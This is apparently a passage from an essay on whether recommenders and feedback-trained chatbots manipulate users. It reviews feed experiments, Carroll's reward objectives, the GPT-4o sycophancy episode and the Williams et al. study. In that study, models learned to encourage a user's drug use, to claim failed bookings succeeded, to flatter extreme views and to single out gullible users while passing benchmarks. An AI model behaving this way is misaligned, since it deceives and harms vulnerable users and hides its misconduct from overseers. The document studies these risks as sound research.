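Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing the kind of preference shift Carroll describes. It supports the claim that recommendations can change people, but it doesn't show that the algorithm promoted conservative posts because users whose views shift engage more. Engagement rose when the algorithm was turned on, but that would also happen if the feed were simply better at serving existing tastes. The slant may also reflect the platform owner's preferences, a possibility Gauthier and colleagues raise.

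In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down the X feeds of 1,256 people. After a week, compared with a control group, those who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers detected changes in anger and sadness while people were scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards.

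The largest and longest of these experiments had a smaller effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit, with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. Some rankings promoted constructive posts, and another added news from credible sources. Together they reduced hostility between parties by about 0.03 SD, including a 1.5-degree smaller gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one. Well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side and support for partisan violence didn't change. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

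In one of their side results, time spent on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly, but time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day. If outsiders can increase use of X with rankings that weren't designed to do so, X's own algorithm was missing some of what keeps people on the site. Time on the site isn't exactly what X trains on, but the result is a reason for caution about assuming that deployed recommenders discover subtle, slow ways of raising their scores.

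Experiments with video give even less evidence of large effects. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a site built to resemble YouTube. In three of them, people chose what to watch from recommendations that were either balanced or slanted three to one towards the side of the video they had just watched. The slant changed what they chose but barely moved their opinions on gun control and the minimum wage, and the few significant effects were at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fourth experiment showed some people increasingly extreme videos and didn't find substantial radicalization either. Sessions lasted about 23 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from longer exposure or on small, vulnerable groups.

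All these experiments changed what people saw, but none changed how far ahead a recommender optimized. To test Carroll's argument directly, a platform could randomly assign users to a myopic or a long-horizon recommender and leave everything else alone, which an outside researcher can't do with a browser extension. The platform could then check whether the groups came to want different content and whether that change raised engagement.

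### Other explanations and slow change

Some people who otherwise take AI risk seriously doubt Russell's claim that algorithms have already reshaped their users. They argue that making someone more predictable is hard, and that any gain in clicks could easily be too small to notice next to random noise and the much larger gain from showing people what they already like. Some add that an incentive is a good reason to investigate, but that armchair theories about billions of people are usually wrong and should count for less than even mediocre data. They also give little weight to agreement among recommender researchers, since many of them may have entered the field because they already found the worry convincing.

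Another possible explanation for why social media seems so extreme is that people go looking for extreme content. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022), by Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, tracked the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020, for a median of 133 days. It found that people with high levels of racial or gender resentment often reached extremist YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019, so the study provides little evidence about earlier years. The researchers also treat a subscription as a sign of what someone already wanted, but Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm affects whom people follow, at least on X.

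Creators respond to engagement too. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay notes that US politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. An engagement metric can make posts angrier in this way even if the recommender doesn't change what users want. Some of the apparent extremism may also arise because people now see their opponents' worst behaviour picked from hundreds of millions of people rather than thousands, and their intuitions about how common it is haven't adjusted.

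People who worry about manipulation can reply that experiments lasting minutes or weeks will miss changes that take years. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the X study's researchers works, makes this point about the study's null result on partisanship, saying that opinions on current issues may move quickly while deeper identities take much longer. Experiments on a few thousand users also don't change how creators behave, so they miss any effect an algorithm has by changing what people post. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings would have a larger effect if a whole platform adopted them.

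This reply is reasonable, but it only explains why evidence might be missing. It is also less persuasive against some null results than others. Liu and colleagues point out that the typical persuasion experiment they reviewed lasted under two minutes, and that many such experiments still found strong effects. Stray and colleagues report that, in industry experience, six months is long enough for users to finish adjusting to a new ranking. Neither point rules out a drift over several years, which the theory would predict from a system that optimizes for the long term. MIT CSAIL's *The Personalization Experiment* attempts to study longer periods, using a browser extension that slightly modifies people's YouTube recommendations and records how they respond.

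## From recommenders to chatbots: the warning for AI alignment

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learned to write by predicting text. Developers then train the model further on people's reactions to its replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate replies, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. The raters are often paid annotators, but some companies also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give. A system can get a thumbs-up, like a click, by serving someone well or by changing or deceiving them. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, relies heavily on this kind of feedback.

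In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Carroll (2024) said that a system optimizing human feedback will be "incentivized to obtain positive feedback by any means necessary". *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that chatbot developers can use two training methods that are standard for recommenders, retraining a deployed system on users' reactions and training with simulated users. But a chatbot has more ways to influence people, because a recommender picks from existing posts, while a chatbot writes a new reply for one person, sometimes with a memory of what that person has said before.

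### Whose approval counts

In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If developers have trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her health worries works better than constantly encouraging good habits. Alice ends up satisfied with her diet and the assistant, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

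Engagement training scores each step by the user's preferences at that step, whereas in RLHF the rater judges a reply after seeing it. Carroll and colleagues compare RLHF to an objective they call final reward, in which the person's last cognitive state, $\theta_H$, is used to score everything that came before. People often judge better with hindsight, but this objective ignores Bob's initial objection to conspiracy theories. Under final reward, pushing them on him becomes worthwhile from the first step rather than the third, because converted Bob scores the push at +100, while ordinary Bob would have scored being left alone at only +10.

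A chatbot may change the person rating it only slightly and briefly. Someone who falls for a confident tone will approve a wrong answer, and the score won't show that they would have objected had they known it was wrong. Carroll and colleagues list flattery, authoritativeness and hiding information among the tactics that RLHF may encourage, and suggest that this may help explain sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter people and agree with them.

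Developers could instead learn what a person approves of at the start and train the system on that. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained this way for a user called Charlie, who initially endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them, which they call lock-in. Retraining on fresh feedback might not help, because by then he may sincerely ask for more of the same. A fixed target can also still give the system a reason to influence people. Derek, the would-be poet, initially wants a life he would hate, so a system serving his initial wishes would push him into it.

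The paper finds a serious weakness in each of the eight objectives it compares, which differ mainly in whose preferences score the system's behaviour:

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's current ones | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The ones the person ends up with | Ignores all earlier objections |
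| Initial reward | The ones the person started with | Can lock people in or make them miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The ones they would have had without the system | Gives up on improving on natural change, and can still reward harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, but the system must leave their natural course unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, one step at a time | Still rewards influence that pays off immediately, and limits what the system can do |
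| Privileged reward | A single set that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still lead people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

The "UD" in the last row stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy $\pi$ has this property if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

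where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward as judged by the person in cognitive state $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. In other words, no version of the person that could come about would rather the system had stayed idle. ParetoUD then chooses a policy from this set that nobody could improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. The system may still influence people, as long as all their possible selves would accept the result. In Bob's case only inaction qualifies, since ordinary Bob objects to any push. Diana's example has the same numbers, so the rule also forbids the personal trainer from nudging her off the couch.

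A single counterexample shows that an objective isn't safe everywhere, but not how often it would fail in practice. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that matching real training methods to these objectives takes some simplification. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of which self should have the final say.

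### Training a chatbot on thumbs-up

Williams and colleagues tested whether a language model would learn to exploit its users if trained on their approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of their test conversations. Other language models simulated the users and rated the replies. Each round of training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and the next round used new conversations from the updated model.

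Some or all of the simulated users gave gameable feedback, meaning that a system could win their approval through flattery, deception or validation of harmful plans. In the therapy setting, users described a harmful temptation and approved of replies that supported it, so the model learned to encourage these users. Carroll gave the example of Pedro, a fictional user with a methamphetamine addiction who asks whether a small dose would help him get through the week at work. The trained model told him he needed it.

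In the booking setting, the model tried to make a reservation and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when it reported the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to question whether the user should book at all. In a third setting, users asked political questions, and the model learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views.

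The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. This surprised the researchers because the method found new behaviour only through random variation in the model's replies, and the best-rated replies often went directly against its safety training. They saw the same pattern in Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion.

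At first every simulated user was gameable. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rate an honest answer more highly than encouragement to do something they know is harmful. Williams and colleagues therefore reduced the proportion, eventually to 2%. The model learned to single out that 2% and behaved appropriately with everyone else. It could use background information about each user to tell the groups apart, because the gameable users' backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The result also held with other cues, including ones that didn't describe these users as gullible.

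This kind of targeting is hard to detect from average scores. When 2% of the users in training were gameable, the resulting model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The researchers' mitigations helped only partly and could make the behaviour subtler, a pattern Carroll compared to a game of "whack a mole".

The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, and quite often expressed a willingness to deceive users for the users' own good. This resembles intent as Carroll's 2023 paper on manipulation described it, since the reasoning connects the model's behaviour to its effect on the user. But written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrived at its reply, and Williams and colleagues drew no definite conclusion from it.

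The experiment shows a language model acting on an incentive to game its users, and the harm is much easier to recognise than in Carroll's recommender simulation. It provides weaker evidence that the model shifts users' preferences. Pedro was already looking for encouragement, so the model gave him what he wanted at that moment. A user who is told that a failed booking succeeded has a false belief but still wants the same trip.

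A fourth setting comes closer to Carroll's original argument. Simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking, and those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. But Williams and colleagues had written the users' reaction into the simulation, and they call the set-up unrealistic. Conversations in all four settings lasted only one or two turns. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm.

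An obvious objection is that the model behaved badly because the researchers programmed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues reply that their result needs only a small minority of real users to give such feedback, and they offer plausible reasons why some would. People like validation, can't always see what a chatbot has done, and may give feedback long before any harm appears. The result with only 2% of users gameable is therefore more important than the more dramatic results with all users gameable. Williams and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead human annotators about factual and coding questions. But a simulation can't establish how many real users are gameable, or whether their ratings are consistent enough for a model to learn from.

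### The GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

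The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and had probably amplified the problem. Because several things changed at once, nobody outside the company can say how much of the effect came from the ratings.

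Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the model. A small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard tests looked good, though none specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Choosing between versions by how much people like them can favour a model that wins approval in the wrong way, as the outer loop did in Krueger's experiments.

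In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. As with clickbait, focusing on longer-term satisfaction should help if flattery eventually makes people trust a chatbot less, but it could also reward slower forms of influence, such as encouraging dependence.

The Washington Post's *Your chatbot friend might be messing with your mind* (2025) reported that the update had used versions of the methods in the therapy experiment. Carroll told the newspaper, "We knew that the economic incentives were there", but said he had not expected major labs to adopt the practice so soon, given the clear risks. He also worried that harm would be harder to detect from chatbots than from social media, where views and likes are public. If a chatbot misbehaved with only a small fraction of users,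 he said, only the company could find those conversations. OpenAI caught its sycophantic update quickly, but the change was noticeable in ordinary use, and a model that misbehaved only with people like Pedro might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

The episode is better evidence about real training than any simulation. It suggests that rewarding approval helped make a deployed chatbot more sycophantic, though it doesn't show that the chatbot changed what its users wanted.

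### Where the analogy is weaker

Sycophancy in a chatbot doesn't prove that training rewarded it, since sycophancy can have causes other than feedback. Some language models are about as sycophantic before any RL as after it, perhaps because the internet text they learn from contains many conversations between people who agree. Williams and colleagues accept that it is somewhat unclear how much of the sycophancy in existing chatbots comes from RL.

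Chatbot developers can also choose other signals. OpenAI was already combining user ratings with measures of whether answers were correct, safe and in line with its written principles. Who does the rating may also matter. John Schulman, an AI researcher quoted in the newsletter Interconnects, thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. Williams and colleagues consider paid annotators harder to game in one respect, since the model usually has no information about the individual who will rate it. It can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

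*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) shows how much developers' choices can matter. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. The models could substantially change people's beliefs in either direction. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. However, models that promoted the theory were rated as more informative and collaborative than models that debunked it, so a developer who trained on those ratings alone would have rewarded the misleading models.

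Developers have commercial reasons to use such ratings anyway. User feedback costs them nothing, and more satisfied users may use the product more. Developers of companion apps, which offer AI friends and partners, go further and openly optimize for engagement. The Washington Post reported that users of popular companion apps such as Character.ai and Chai spend almost five times as many minutes a day on them as ChatGPT users spend on ChatGPT. These apps are the chatbots most like recommenders, because both are judged by how long people stay.

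Winning approval for one reply is also much easier than changing someone's preferences over months. A study by OpenAI and MIT of nearly 1,000 people found that those who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Chatbots may make people lonely and dependent, or lonely people may use chatbots more.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a field experiment on slow influence that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage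 point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points.

The large effect of the open conversation fits with other experiments. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes tests across nearly 20,000 text conversations in which AI models changed people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Tadepalli argues that this ability has not led to persuasion in the real world. Velez and colleagues suggest that this is because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations, so experiments that assign people to such conversations probably overstate the risk.

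This is evidence against the idea that a chatbot can easily reshape people's opinions in the background, and it fits the small effects found in most experiments on social media feeds. It doesn't test Carroll's mechanism directly, because the researchers told the chatbot what to argue, whereas a system trained on approval would pursue whatever changes raised its ratings. Approval training would also tend to make a chatbot agree with its users, and reinforcing a view may be easier than reversing it. A small average also doesn't rule out large effects on a few people. If 2% of users had shifted by one standard deviation and nobody else had moved, the average shift would have been 0.02 standard deviations, which is less than the researchers found.
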